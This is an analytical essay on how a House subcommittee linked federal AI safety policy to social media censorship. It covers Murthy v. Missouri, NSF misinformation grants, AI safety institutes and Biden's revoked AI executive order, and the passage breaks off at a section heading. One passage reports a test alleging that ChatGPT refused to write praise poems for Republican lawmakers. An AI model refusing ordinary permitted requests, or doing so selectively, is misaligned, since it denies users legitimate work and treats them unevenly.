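# How the House Weaponization Subcommittee helped tie "AI safety" to "censorship" in Republican politics

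## The subcommittee and its case against misinformation research

The House Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government, chaired by Republican Jim Jordan of Ohio, investigated federal agencies during the 118th Congress, from January 2023 to the end of 2024. Much of its work concerned online speech. Jordan and the Republican majority argued that federal officials, technology companies and university researchers had together suppressed lawful opinions in the name of fighting misinformation. In 2024 they extended the argument to artificial intelligence, and in a December report they described federal AI safety policy as a means of controlling speech. The second Trump administration soon talked about AI in similar terms, but it is harder to say whether it took them from the subcommittee. The answer depends in good part on what the subcommittee had actually found about misinformation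 research.

The House created the subcommittee within its Judiciary Committee in January 2023, on a party-line vote. It had twelve Republican and nine Democratic members by February 2024, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024). The Republicans included Thomas Massie, Elise Stefanik, Matt Gaetz and Harriet Hageman. Stacey Plaskett, the delegate from the US Virgin Islands, led the Democrats and complained that the majority gave them the bare minimum of notice and did not tell them who would testify. The panel could hold hearings, demand documents and question witnesses under oath. It could not pass a law, prosecute anyone or order an agency to stop what it was doing, so any effect it had came through publicity and more powerful people who took up its findings.

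The subcommittee released its 17,019-page final report on December 20, 2024, and lapsed with that Congress two weeks later. The report included depositions and transcribed interviews, of which the subcommittee had conducted 99, according to Fox News' *House Weaponization panel releases 17,000-page report exposing 'two-tiered system of government'* (2024). Besides speech, its subjects included the FBI's treatment of whistleblowers and unannounced visits by tax officials. The majority counted the shutdown of "disinformation" research by universities and other groups among its successes.

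### What the terms mean

Online platforms employ trust and safety teams to write and enforce rules on abuse, fraud and harmful content. Content moderation is the part users notice. Platforms put warning labels on posts, delete them, "demote" them so that fewer people see them, and suspend accounts (law firm Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Murthy v. Missouri*, 2024). A private company can do all of this without violating the First Amendment, which restrains only the government.

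Jawboning is when officials pressure a company, though the law firm Dorsey uses the word for any official encouragement, public or private, to regulate false content better. The subcommittee objected to pressure on a company to suppress speech that the government could not lawfully ban itself, which is narrower and more serious. The difference matters because officials may argue with a platform, criticise it and tell it that a post is wrong, but they may not threaten it.

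Unlike trust and safety teams, which judge what people post, AI safety teams mostly judge what AI systems can do. They try to keep those systems from causing serious harm, for instance by testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether people could lose control of it. The two fields overlap when a developer decides what a chatbot will refuse to write, because those choices look a lot like content moderation. Some official documents also count bias and misinformation as AI safety issues. The subcommittee's later argument about AI depended on that overlap.

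### Pressure from the White House

Jordan summarized the case in a February 2024 opening statement, printed by the House Judiciary Committee. He said that officials pressed the platforms to remove posts, and that the platforms gave way because they needed the White House's goodwill on policy, adding, "We call that coercion." He also said that university researchers working with the government sent the platforms lists of links, and that federal grants then paid for software to do the same job faster. In his account, this was censorship by proxy, because every private party was doing what the Constitution forbids the government to do.

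These are separate claims, and the quality of the evidence varies widely, with the best evidence being for White House pressure on companies. Jordan named two White House officials, Andy Slavitt and Rob Flaherty, who had told Facebook to take down posts, and described White House complaints that YouTube was leaving up "borderline" videos that broke none of its rules. Internal Amazon emails showed staff wondering whether the administration wanted books removed or only pushed down in search results. The material at issue was often neither dangerous nor false. According to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026), court documents in the main lawsuit mention a meme of Leonardo DiCaprio pointing at a television and posts on the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

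In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook's owner, Meta, wrote to Jordan that senior Biden officials had repeatedly pressured the company in 2021 to take down COVID-19 content, including humour and satire. He wrote that the pressure was wrong and that the company should have been more outspoken about it. Zuckerberg was the person best placed to make this admission, and it shows that the subcommittee did not invent the pressure. But he also wrote that the decision to remove content had been Meta's own. The subcommittee's final report, in the passage that Fox News quoted, said more simply that Facebook "gave in to this pressure".

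Critics answer that Republicans often mistook annoyance for threats. Mike Masnick's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (Techdirt, 2026) gives an example from the same lawsuit. The trial judge cited an expletive-laden email from a Biden official to Instagram as proof of coercion, though the official was complaining that Biden's own account could not gain followers. More broadly, critics argue that platforms had their own reasons to moderate. Facebook was already demoting misleading election claims in 2016 and removing health misinformation in 2018, well before Biden took office. The pressure may still have had an effect, but these earlier policies make it hard to say which removals would have happened without it, and the outcome of the litigation depended on that question.

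### Murthy v. Missouri

Missouri, Louisiana and five individuals sued the Biden administration in 2022. On July 4, 2023, Terry Doughty, a federal district judge in western Louisiana, barred large parts of the government from urging platforms to suppress protected speech. He wrote that the case arguably involved "the most massive attack against free speech" in American history. The Fifth Circuit appeals court narrowed the order but agreed that some officials had applied "unrelenting pressure". On June 26, 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the order by a 6-3 vote in *Murthy v. Missouri*.

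The Court decided the case on standing, the rule that a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would remedy. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order about the future, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would restrict any of them because of an official they were suing, according to the National Law Review. They failed to show this. Howe's *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation* quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who found no "concrete link" between the restrictions and the officials' conduct. Barrett accepted that officials had played a role in some moderation choices, but the platforms had also exercised their own judgment.

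So the six justices in the majority never decided whether the White House had violated the First Amendment. *Murthy v. Missouri*, by the free-speech group FIRE, describes the Court as having sidestepped the question, which seems right, so neither camp can claim the ruling as a verdict on the facts. The subcommittee did benefit from the case, because Justice Samuel Alito, in a dissent joined by two other justices, cited a May 2024 House Judiciary Committee staff report on how Facebook had treated the lab-leak theory (U.S. Supreme Court, *Murthy Dissent*, 2024).

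The lawsuit ended in March 2026 with a settlement that Doughty approved. For ten years, the *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA from threatening social media companies with punishment to make them suppress protected speech. The decree is narrow, covering only the plaintiffs' own posts on five named platforms. Officials may still send platforms information and call a post false. If they break the terms, the court can do little more than order them to retract a statement.

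The government also admitted nothing beyond the general principles in the settlement's text. The settlement is weak evidence of what happened, because by then the two sides hardly disagreed about it. Donald Trump had signed Executive Order 14149 on the first day of his new term, declaring that the previous administration had censored Americans, and the settlement opens by quoting it. Two of the original plaintiffs, Jayanta Bhattacharya and Martin Kulldorff, had left the case because they had taken posts on the defendants' side, Bhattacharya as director of the National Institutes of Health.

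Courts have continued to apply the underlying rule, and not only to Democrats. In a later COVID-19 suit, discussed in Goldman's *COVID Jawboning Lawsuit Dismissed (For Now)*, the judge required signs of future coercion and found none. In April 2026, a court ruled against Pam Bondi, Trump's attorney general, for demanding that platforms censor speech, according to Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026).

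### The universities that flagged posts

Jordan's claim about the universities rested mainly on the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked rumours about voting during the 2020 election. Stanford and the University of Washington ran it with the analysis firm Graphika and a laboratory at the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Jordan said the project began at the federal government's request and sent the platforms thousands of links "to be censored". This part of his account is awkward because Trump was president in 2020.

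Renée DiResta, who helped lead the project and later had to defend it in court, has described how it worked. Analysts, most of them undergraduates, opened a file on each rumour. Outsiders could send tips, and the project invited both national parties to do so. When a post seemed to significantly break a platform's own rules, the analysts sometimes passed the file to the platform. According to *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (DiResta, 2026), the platforms took no action about two-thirds of the time, and when they did act they mostly added a label. DiResta traces the much-repeated figure of 22 million censored tweets to a count that the researchers published after the election, which covered tweets in the most viral rumours, not tweets that had been removed.

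DiResta is an interested party, but the courts have since looked at the records. In May 2023 America First Legal, a group founded by Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued the researchers on behalf of two of the *Murthy* plaintiffs, Jill Hines and Jim Hoft. Judge Doughty, who had issued the 2023 order, let the plaintiffs seek evidence through discovery and then dismissed the case on July 1, 2026. The project had received one post by Hines, in a batch of more than 200 pages from the Democratic National Committee, and an analyst had marked it as outside the project's scope. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on November 24, 2026. *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (DiResta, 2026) quotes the ruling: "Discovery revealed no communication between the EIP and Facebook about Hines."

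Hoft's half of the case is less clear-cut, because in some of the nineteen files about his website, The Gateway Pundit, the researchers did recommend that platforms remove posts. According to the passages of Doughty's ruling in Techdirt, platforms sometimes answered that the post broke no rule and sometimes that they had already labelled it, while some files recorded only that the platform had "actioned" it. Academics did ask companies to take down political speech, and a person can reasonably dislike that, but nobody has produced evidence that the government was behind the requests. DiResta goes too far in writing that the theory "has lost in every court that has examined the evidence", since the Fifth Circuit accepted much of it in 2023, at least about federal officials, and the 2026 rulings concern standing and jurisdiction. But the plaintiffs had three years and access to the files, and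 they produced very little evidence against the researchers themselves.

Stanford still spent millions of dollars defending the researchers. It closed its Internet Observatory, the centre that had led the work, and DiResta lost her job there.

### The National Science Foundation report

The subcommittee made the last part of its argument, about money, in a staff report published on February 5, 2024. The report targeted the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, and in particular Track F, a grant programme begun in 2021 for tools against online misinformation. Track F made 12 first grants of $750,000 each, then gave six of the projects up to $5 million more each, for a total of up to $39 million.

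The staff's most quoted example was WiseDex, a University of Michigan project with one of the first-round grants. Platforms write general rules against misinformation and then have to find the posts that break them among millions of others. The team planned to combine software with the judgments of panels of ordinary people, so that a company could match many more posts to claims it had already decided to act against. In notes for a first presentation to the NSF, the team described its customers as "policymakers at platforms" who wanted to hand hard judgments to someone outside the company, and said the service would help them by "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship".

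That line was useful to Jordan because the researchers had used the word themselves while asking for public money, and he read it aloud the next day at a hearing on AI. Other proposals were nearly as useful to the majority. One team wanted to help groups it thought especially open to misinformation, including military veterans, older adults and rural communities. Another wrote about Americans who hold the Bible and the Constitution sacred and prefer primary sources to expert consensus. Jordan took this to mean that the government thought such people were "too stupid to know what's true", which was a hostile reading, though the proposal was condescending.

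The customers in the Michigan line, "policymakers at platforms," are company employees who write company rules. The documents show that the government paid researchers to build a tool, that the researchers meant to offer it to private firms, and that they thought of moderation loosely as censorship. The documents do not show an official choosing which claims the tool would look for, or a platform removing a post on the government's orders. Censorship by proxy requires one of those, or something close to it.

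The NSF answered that it does not engage in censorship, has no role in platforms' content policies, and was studying manipulated media because Congress had told it to. The Michigan team presented WiseDex as a way to help companies enforce their own rules more consistently. Neither answer fully addresses the strongest version of the complaint, which doesn't depend on the government ordering anyone to remove speech. If public money makes it easier to suppress a category of speech, and the people defining that category mostly share one political outlook, the government has favored one side of the debate whether or not it meant to. That is a fair argument about what the state should fund, but it is a much narrower claim than the one on the report's cover, where the staff accused the NSF of funding tools to "censor online speech" and of trying to hide it.

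Massie put into the hearing record the text of a bill to ban federal spending on disinformation research grants. The NSF restricted such grants without a new law. On April 18, 2025, three months into Trump's second term, it announced that it would no longer support research aimed at combating misinformation, disinformation or "malinformation" (true information used to mislead) if the work could be used to infringe Americans' protected speech. It began cancelling existing grants the same day, saying they no longer matched its priorities, and had cancelled about 400 in the first round and more than a thousand by the middle of May. Those totals include more projects on diversity and inclusion than on misinformation, so they overstate the loss to misinformation research. The NSF's explanation followed Executive Order 14149 almost phrase for phrase, including the charge that such work advanced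 a "preferred narrative" on matters of public debate.

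## How the argument was extended to AI safety

The subcommittee held its hearing on AI on February 6, 2024, the day after its staff published the NSF report. Jordan opened by warning that the government was using AI tools "to limit speech in real time and at scale", according to the House Judiciary Committee's printed transcript. He described a faster version of what the panel had spent a year investigating. Because software, unlike people, can read every post, Massie imagined a single bureaucrat using it to censor millions of people at once. Kelly Armstrong of North Dakota expected software to stop people from posting on certain topics in the first place.

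All of this was about the government using AI as a tool. Harriet Hageman of Wyoming raised the same worry that day in a statement, *Without adequate oversight, AI will be a ruthless weapon* (Hageman, 2024), which asked for oversight of federal employees who might turn AI against conservatives. AI safety, in the sense of testing models for dangerous abilities, hardly came up. The exception was Greg Lukianoff, the head of the free-speech group FIRE, who was more worried about the government controlling what AI may say.

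### Three views of the executive order

"Alignment" is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. In *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*, Lukianoff (2024) warned that a "regulatory panic" could let a few Americans decide, in the name of "safety" or "alignment", which ideas and questions everyone else is permitted. He didn't accuse any agency of having done this. He was most afraid that heavy regulation would leave AI to the government or to a handful of established companies, whose biases would shape what everyone could learn. He proposed competition between many models as the remedy.

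Massie asked Lukianoff about EO 14110, President Biden's order on AI from the previous October, calling it chilling and basically an attempt to ban AI. Lukianoff didn't endorse this view. He thought parts of the order were good, but it worried him overall because it assumed that hate speech should be regulated. He said that 23 years of defending students and professors had shown him how tame a remark could be and still be labeled hate speech. Massie answered that officials were "literally trying to ban math and powerful computers".

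That misdescribes the order, which required the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government but did not ban any models. Lukianoff's objection was more useful because it identified a vague term that a later draft could define or drop.

The Democrats' witness was Norman Eisen, a Brookings Institution fellow who had been their counsel in Trump's first impeachment. Eisen (2024) wrote in *Testimony of Ambassador Norman L. Eisen (Ret.)* that the First Amendment allows the government to make its views on safety known to AI companies. At the hearing he widened this to "safety or other concerns" and added that the government may support research on AI. This seems right as a statement of the law, but it leaves open when a concern voiced by a powerful agency becomes more than advice. Nobody at the hearing pressed him on that question. The Republicans asked about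 an NSF grant and an old tweet, and the Democrats mostly asked what Trump might do in a second term.

Even Lee Fang, an independent journalist the majority had invited as a witness, was careful about the evidence. Darrell Issa of California wanted him to agree that the NSF's Track F grants by definition used federal money to decide which speech people hear. Fang said only that the concern was there, and that using such contracts to censor Americans would be wrong "if there is evidence" of it. Issa replied, "Clearly there was," and moved on to another witness.

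### The poem test

Lukianoff testified that FIRE had asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to write a poem on why Jim Jordan was the best politician in the country, and that it refused. FIRE then made the same request for every member of the panel. By his account, ChatGPT refused only for Republicans, among them Dan Bishop of North Carolina, and produced generic verses for Matt Gaetz and Hageman.

Democratic staff tried it too, and within minutes Stacey Plaskett had a ChatGPT poem praising Jordan. She began to read it aloud, but Jordan stopped her and accepted it for the record. By the end of the hearing she had entered poems praising 11 of the 12 Republican members, including Bishop but not Warren Davidson of Ohio, who had just joined the panel.

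Lukianoff replied that ChatGPT responds differently at different times, that FIRE had screenshots, and that the inconsistency always favoured the same side. He could have been right, because a chatbot chooses its words partly at random and one successful poem doesn't rule out a bias. Testing for bias would require repeating the same request many times for each politician and comparing how often the model refused. Neither Lukianoff nor the Democrats said how many attempts they had made, and the Democrats' requests also had slightly different wording. The poems do show that ChatGPT had no fixed rule against praising these Republicans.

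In December the subcommittee's staff repeated Lukianoff's claim in their report on AI and left out the Democrats' poems, although these were in the hearing record. That omission was bad, but a bigger problem was that nobody at the hearing offered evidence that an official had asked OpenAI, a private company, to make ChatGPT refuse anything. Lukianoff himself blamed the opinions of the elite college graduates who program AI. If he was right, the poems are a reason to want more competing models, as he did, but not evidence of federal censorship.

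### The December report

The subcommittee's staff described two threats in "Censorship's Next Frontier," published on December 18, 2024, two days before the panel's final report. The first, already raised at the February hearing, was that the government would pay for AI tools and use them to censor people. The second, which was new as an official finding of the panel, was that the government would censor AI itself by pressing developers to build models that give only approved answers.

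Michael Shellenberger, a journalist who had testified to the subcommittee about Twitter's internal files, linked social media censorship to AI policy before the subcommittee did. In *AI For The People*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Shellenberger (2023) argued that internet users, not the government or the big technology companies, should control the AI that filters what they see. The subcommittee's staff added a detailed charge against the Biden administration's AI policy.

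Hageman later quoted the core of that charge in an op-ed, *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* (Hageman 2026). The staff wrote that the administration had regulated new models "directly and indirectly", pressing companies to "advance equity" and to stop "algorithmic discrimination". They said the companies then "raced to comply with the government's directives" and let officials inspect models before release.

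To support this, the staff set out a timeline of measures the government had called voluntary. These included commitments leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023, guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and agreements to let the government test new models. The staff argued that these measures were voluntary in name only, because a company that refused could expect harsher treatment later. The staff concluded that the government meant to make itself the "AI gatekeeper".

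For social media, the subcommittee had emails in which officials demanded the removal of particular posts, but the case about AI rests mostly on published guidance, press releases and signed commitments. These documents show what officials wanted and that companies agreed to it, but they are not enough to show that the companies agreed out of fear. It is still reasonable to doubt that a commitment is voluntary when the White House requests it.

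Some AI companies seem to have been keen to work with governments on AI safety. When Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and senior executives of Microsoft and Meta all praised it in the government's announcement. It is easy for a company to praise a government in public, so this doesn't prove enthusiasm, but it fits Lukianoff's theory at least as well as the staff's. Large developers may welcome safety rules that they can afford to follow and their smaller rivals can't. That would be a good reason to distrust the rules, but it would make the large developers the government's partners rather than its victims.

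The report ended with four recommendations. It said the government should stay out of private companies' decisions on algorithms and data where these concern misinformation or bias, not fund research related to censorship, not work with foreign governments on AI rules that lead to censorship, and avoid needless regulation that gives officials leverage over developers. The first recommendation is fairly precise and would leave plenty of safety work unaffected, but the last depends almost entirely on which regulation counts as needless, and that is what people who disagree about AI safety are arguing about.

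Some House Republicans took a different view of AI policy from the subcommittee's, and the party in the House had not yet settled on one. A bipartisan task force on AI, which House leaders had launched in February 2024, published its own report in the same week. NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* found "a bipartisan appetite to regulate the most dangerous uses of AI".

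### From misinformation to safety institutes

To extend their argument from misinformation to safety institutes, the staff needed to show that officials count misinformation among the harms of AI and that the institutes would use their tests to police it. The first claim is true, and the staff supported it partly with the UK government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. According to the announcement, the institute would test models before and after release and explore all their risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme risk of "humanity losing control of AI completely". The staff quoted this sentence but ended the quotation before the mention of losing control.

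The cut makes one end of a range look like the institute's whole purpose. Even the full sentence doesn't clear the institute, though, because it mentions bias and misinformation, and the announcement also promised tools for checking training data for bias. A bigger problem for the staff's argument is that the institute was British, created by Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, so its plans don't show what an American agency intended. The strongest link to Washington is in the announcement's closing notes, where Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, said the two countries' institutes would work together "in lockstep".

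The American documents are better evidence. NIST, a measurement and standards agency within the Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 to help organisations find and reduce the risks of the AI they build or use. EO 14110 required NIST to write a companion for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. That companion, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), came out in July 2024 and describes twelve risks and suggests actions against them. The overall framework is voluntary.

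NIST's list of twelve risks begins with help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also includes hacking, leaks of private data, copyright infringement, environmental harm and sexual images of children. Three of the entries bear directly on lawful speech. One includes "hateful and disparaging or stereotyping content", another is harmful bias, and the third, "information integrity", covers misinformation campaigns and content that may fail to "distinguish fact from opinion or fiction".

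The staff have a point about that last phrase. Newspaper columnists and politicians blur fact and opinion every day, and a federal agency that advises companies on the problem has moved from engineering towards editorial judgment. NIST was more careful about bias, admitting in a footnote that people can disagree about when a difference in how an AI treats two groups is harmful. But it was still advising private companies on what their products should say about contested subjects, and conservatives could object to that without believing a conspiracy theory.

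NIST was just as careful about weapons. It reported that, in recent studies, language models had given people planning a biological attack little help beyond what a search engine offers, and it recommended continued monitoring in case that changed. It left out speculative risks from future systems, so loss of control is not among the twelve risks it lists. The guidance is therefore an odd description of the work of safety institutes, which exist largely to look for dangerous abilities that models may soon acquire.

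The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) inside NIST after EO 14110 to develop tests and guidelines for advanced AI. On August 29, 2024, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the terms described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, study their abilities and risks, and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The announcement does not mention approving or blocking releases.

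It is also vague about what the institute would look for, mentioning only "safety risks" and "a range of risk areas". A suspicious reader could take those terms to include misinformation. The institute was more specific on November 20, when it set up a taskforce with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The title of the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) gives the taskforce's purpose as testing models "to manage national security capabilities & risks". Its defence and intelligence members would be unlikely choices for a project to police opinions about vaccines.

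The subcommittee's staff knew about the taskforce, because they cited its announcement, but none of their four recommendations deals with biological, chemical or cyber risks. Even if Congress adopted all four, it would still be unclear whether the government may test a model to see if it helps someone make a nerve agent. This is a serious gap in a report on federal AI safety policy, because these dangers are the main reason governments give for testing models before release. Readers can't judge whether the tests are a pretext without considering the dangers.

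The institutes did take some interest in content. Around the same time, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million in funding commitments for an international network of safety institutes, which the AISI chaired, to study the risks of synthetic content (text, pictures and sound made by AI). Such research can help trace sexual images of children or expose a fraudster's cloned voice, and it can also cover political fakes. This is closer to the staff's worry than anything in the testing agreements, though funding research on fakes is very different from deciding what a chatbot may say.

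### Google and Gemini

The staff also had an example of AI that its makers had plainly steered. In February 2024, about two weeks after the hearing, users found that Google's Gemini drew America's Founding Fathers and Nazi-era German soldiers as Black or Asian. Google apologised and stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. The company said it had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where that made no sense.

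It was a ridiculous failure, and it showed that a developer's ideas about fairness can make a model misrepresent history to everyone who uses it. The failure would support the charge of censorship if federal pressure had led Google to tune Gemini that way. The best evidence on this came from a Google manager, who testified to the subcommittee that external testing was the only commitment requested by the White House that Google was not already meeting.

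The commitments included work on avoiding harmful bias. If the manager was right, Google was already doing that work for its own reasons when the White House asked. The testimony the subcommittee collected suggests that Google acted independently. A Google employee does have a motive to say so, and Google may have guessed early what the administration would like, but that is speculation.

The testimony does support the other half of the staff's case. External testing was what changed when the White House got involved, and a gatekeeper would need external testing.

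### The gatekeeper argument

The argument about gatekeeping is stronger without Gemini, the poems or a cropped quotation. A new model is very expensive to develop, and its maker loses money and falls further behind competitors with every week of delay. An official who can hold it back therefore has leverage over the company. The official doesn't have to mention politics or put a demand in writing, because a company that knows the administration's views can adjust the model's answers before submitting it. Users wouldn't notice, because they never see the answers a chatbot was trained not to give, whereas someone whose post disappears can at least complain.

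Recent history supports this worry. Facebook felt pressure from the White House even though officials had no legal power over its posts. The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* couldn't trace a restriction to an official, and doing so would be even harder with AI. Agencies also drift from their original purpose, so a body that tests for bioweapons today could be testing for "information integrity" in five years. A Senate Commerce Committee document argues that CISA, the cybersecurity agency, drifted in this way. Congress created CISA with support from both parties to protect national security, but the document calls it "an unaccountable censorship agency". Although that label is exaggerated, Fang told the February hearing that CISA had acted on a false tip and lobbied Twitter to restrict a *New York Times* reporter's tweet about a slow vote count in Wisconsin.

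The AISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to their models and a chance to offer advice, but the companies remained free to release what they liked. This is a good reply to the charge that the government was already controlling AI in 2024, but a weaker one to the warning about future control, because voluntary testing can become compulsory and some supporters of AI safety would like it to.

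A better reply is to concede that officials have leverage and to limit what they may use it for. Congress could restrict testing to named dangers such as weapons and hacking, require testers to publish their criteria, and forbid them to consider the political or social opinions in a model's output. A developer could then challenge a decision that went beyond those limits. It is much easier to argue in court over whether a model helps people build a pathogen than over whether it is "safe". Officials would keep some leverage, as they do over any publisher the government inspects or buys from, but they would find it harder to use quietly.

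This reply depends on separating tests for dangerous abilities from judgments about opinions, which the staff's report does not seem to do. Its first recommendation, to keep the government out of decisions about misinformation and bias, comes close to making that distinction. It would have let the AISI keep testing for weapons and hacking, and it would have addressed most of the valid parts of the complaint about NIST's guidance. The staff made their best proposal harder to notice by treating the institute itself as part of the censorship.

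## The revoked executive order and Vance's speech in Paris

Much of the policy that the subcommittee's staff attacked in December 2024 came from EO 14110, which Trump revoked a month later, on the first day of his second term. The timing is weak evidence that the attack led to the revocation, because Trump had promised to cancel the order more than a year earlier, before the subcommittee held its hearing on AI, and most of the order had little to do with speech.

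### What the order required

Biden signed EO 14110 on October 30, 2023. The full text, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), takes up 36 pages of the Federal Register and ranges from visas for engineers to software in prisons. Most of it directs federal agencies to write reports, plans and guidance.

Biden's order mainly required AI companies to report to the government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Developers of the most powerful models had to report their training runs and the security around them. They also had to report who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that determine its answers) and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

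This duty applied to what the order called a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, be trained on broad data and be able to do many different things. It also had to be very good, or easy to make very good, at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health. Biden's three examples were helping non-experts build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from using these abilities.

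Developers can't easily know before training whether a model will fit that description, so the order also set a threshold based on computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote better criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Running at full capacity, such a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach the general threshold.

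NIST was supposed to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had done on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find software flaws or replicate itself. They also had to report tests on "the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events", a phrase vague enough to mean operating machinery or spreading propaganda. The reporting rules did not require a company to get permission before releasing a model.

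Biden was considering regulation as well as reports. He told the Department of Homeland Security to study how AI might help people make weapons of mass destruction, and to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that posed such a risk, which could have led to a licensing system. People who feared a federal gatekeeper could point to this provision, even though it concerned only weapons. Massie was still wrong to say that the order came close to banning AI.

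### Bias and speech in the order

The order dealt with discrimination mainly in a separate section on civil rights, which covered decisions such as who gets parole, public benefits, a job with a federal contractor or an apartment. In it, Biden told the housing department to issue guidance on how landlords' tenant-screening software might violate existing law. A program that rejects a tenant isn't expressing an opinion, so it is hard to see how rules for it could be censorship.

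Republicans still had reason to see the section as political. Biden wrote that AI policy must be consistent with his administration's "dedication to advancing equity", and he wanted agencies to check whether software for public benefits produced "equitable" outcomes. That goal is more contested than obeying discrimination law.

The order's passages on speech are shorter and scattered. Biden listed disinformation among the harms of irresponsible AI, alongside fraud and bias. He asked the Commerce Department to study ways to label and detect AI-made content, and planned guidance on labelling the government's own content. He also wanted agencies to receive advice on safeguards against "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs" from generative AI. A lot of lawful political speech is inflammatory. The advice was about the government's own use of AI, and a government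 may decide what its own chatbot says. But companies that sell to the government also sell to everyone else, and may not want to build two versions.

The order's definition of red-teaming gave critics a better argument. It listed "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among the flaws that testers look for, alongside unforeseen behaviour and misuse. Because companies had to report the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, NIST could have written that guidance so that developers had to tell the government how their models performed on bias as well as on weapons. Such reporting would still not have let officials choose a chatbot's answers. But the order did mix bias with weapons at the one point where it placed a legal duty on developers. Limiting the reports to the three dangers in the order's definition of the models it covered would have avoided this.

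### From a rally to the party platform

At a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on December 2, 2023, Trump promised to cancel Biden's executive order on AI on his first day and outlaw using AI "to censor the speech of American citizens", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. CNN (2023) covered the rally mainly for his claim that Biden was the real threat to democracy. The Post Millennial, a conservative site, quoted Trump as saying that Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's homeland security secretary, had just admitted to "weaponizing artificial intelligence" against Americans for their political speech. The Examiner reported this as Trump's claim, and wrote only that Mayorkas thought AI was on the "right path" to dealing with its risks, including misinformation.

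The rally took place nine weeks before the subcommittee's hearing on AI and a year before its staff's report on the subject, so neither can have given Trump the idea. The panel's earlier work on social media might have, since it had spent most of that year investigating officials and online speech and had "weaponization" in its name. But Republican complaints about online censorship were common by then, and Trump already had his own reason to care about the subject, because the big platforms had suspended him in January 2021.

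The two halves of the pledge were largely unrelated. Cancelling EO 14110 would not stop a department from using AI to search for political posts, and the government could ban such searches while keeping the order. Trump combined them without explaining the connection, and the subcommittee's staff later tried to supply one.

The Republican Party adopted the pledge in its 2024 platform, which a committee approved on July 8 and convention delegates adopted a week later, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. The party called the order "dangerous" and said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Defense One (2024) reported that the party instead wanted AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". TIME reported that the plan worried some AI experts. Trump's own speech is a simpler explanation than the subcommittee's work for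 a promise to repeal the order in the name of free speech, though the subcommittee had held its hearing by July and could have influenced the wording.

Some opponents of the order hardly mentioned speech. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, blamed Biden for claiming "so much unilateral authority over AI policy" through a 110-page order. In a statement reprinted in the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, he said this had politicised AI and derailed growing bipartisan support for a law. His complaint was about how Biden made policy, so someone who wanted strict testing of AI models could agree with it.

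Technology investors were also moving towards Trump. The Tech Oversight Project's *Project 2025 and RNC platform* (2024), a compilation by a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, cites press reports of a June 2024 fundraiser in San Francisco. Executives and venture capitalists there embraced Trump's "business-friendly" platform, though their support doesn't show what they thought of the order.

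Investors had a plausible commercial objection to the order. Many start-ups build on models whose weights anyone can download, and Biden had asked the Commerce Department to consider regulating the most powerful of these models. The order's reporting threshold was far too high to affect a small company directly, but investors could reasonably fear that later rules would apply more widely.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas made the censorship argument more fully, but in a document that appeared too late to explain the revocation. In autumn 2025 his Senate Commerce Committee warned that "anti-free speech bureaucrats" were moving on from social media to AI. It recommended that, before considering any new AI regulation, Congress set limits to stop federal AI programmes, including the renamed AI Safety Institute, from restricting speech "in the name of addressing so-called harms". The language is hostile,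 but the proposal would restrain the government's testers without abolishing them. It would also apply under either party, since Cruz's staff objected to unelected officials having too much power "regardless of who occupies the White House".

### The orders of January 2025

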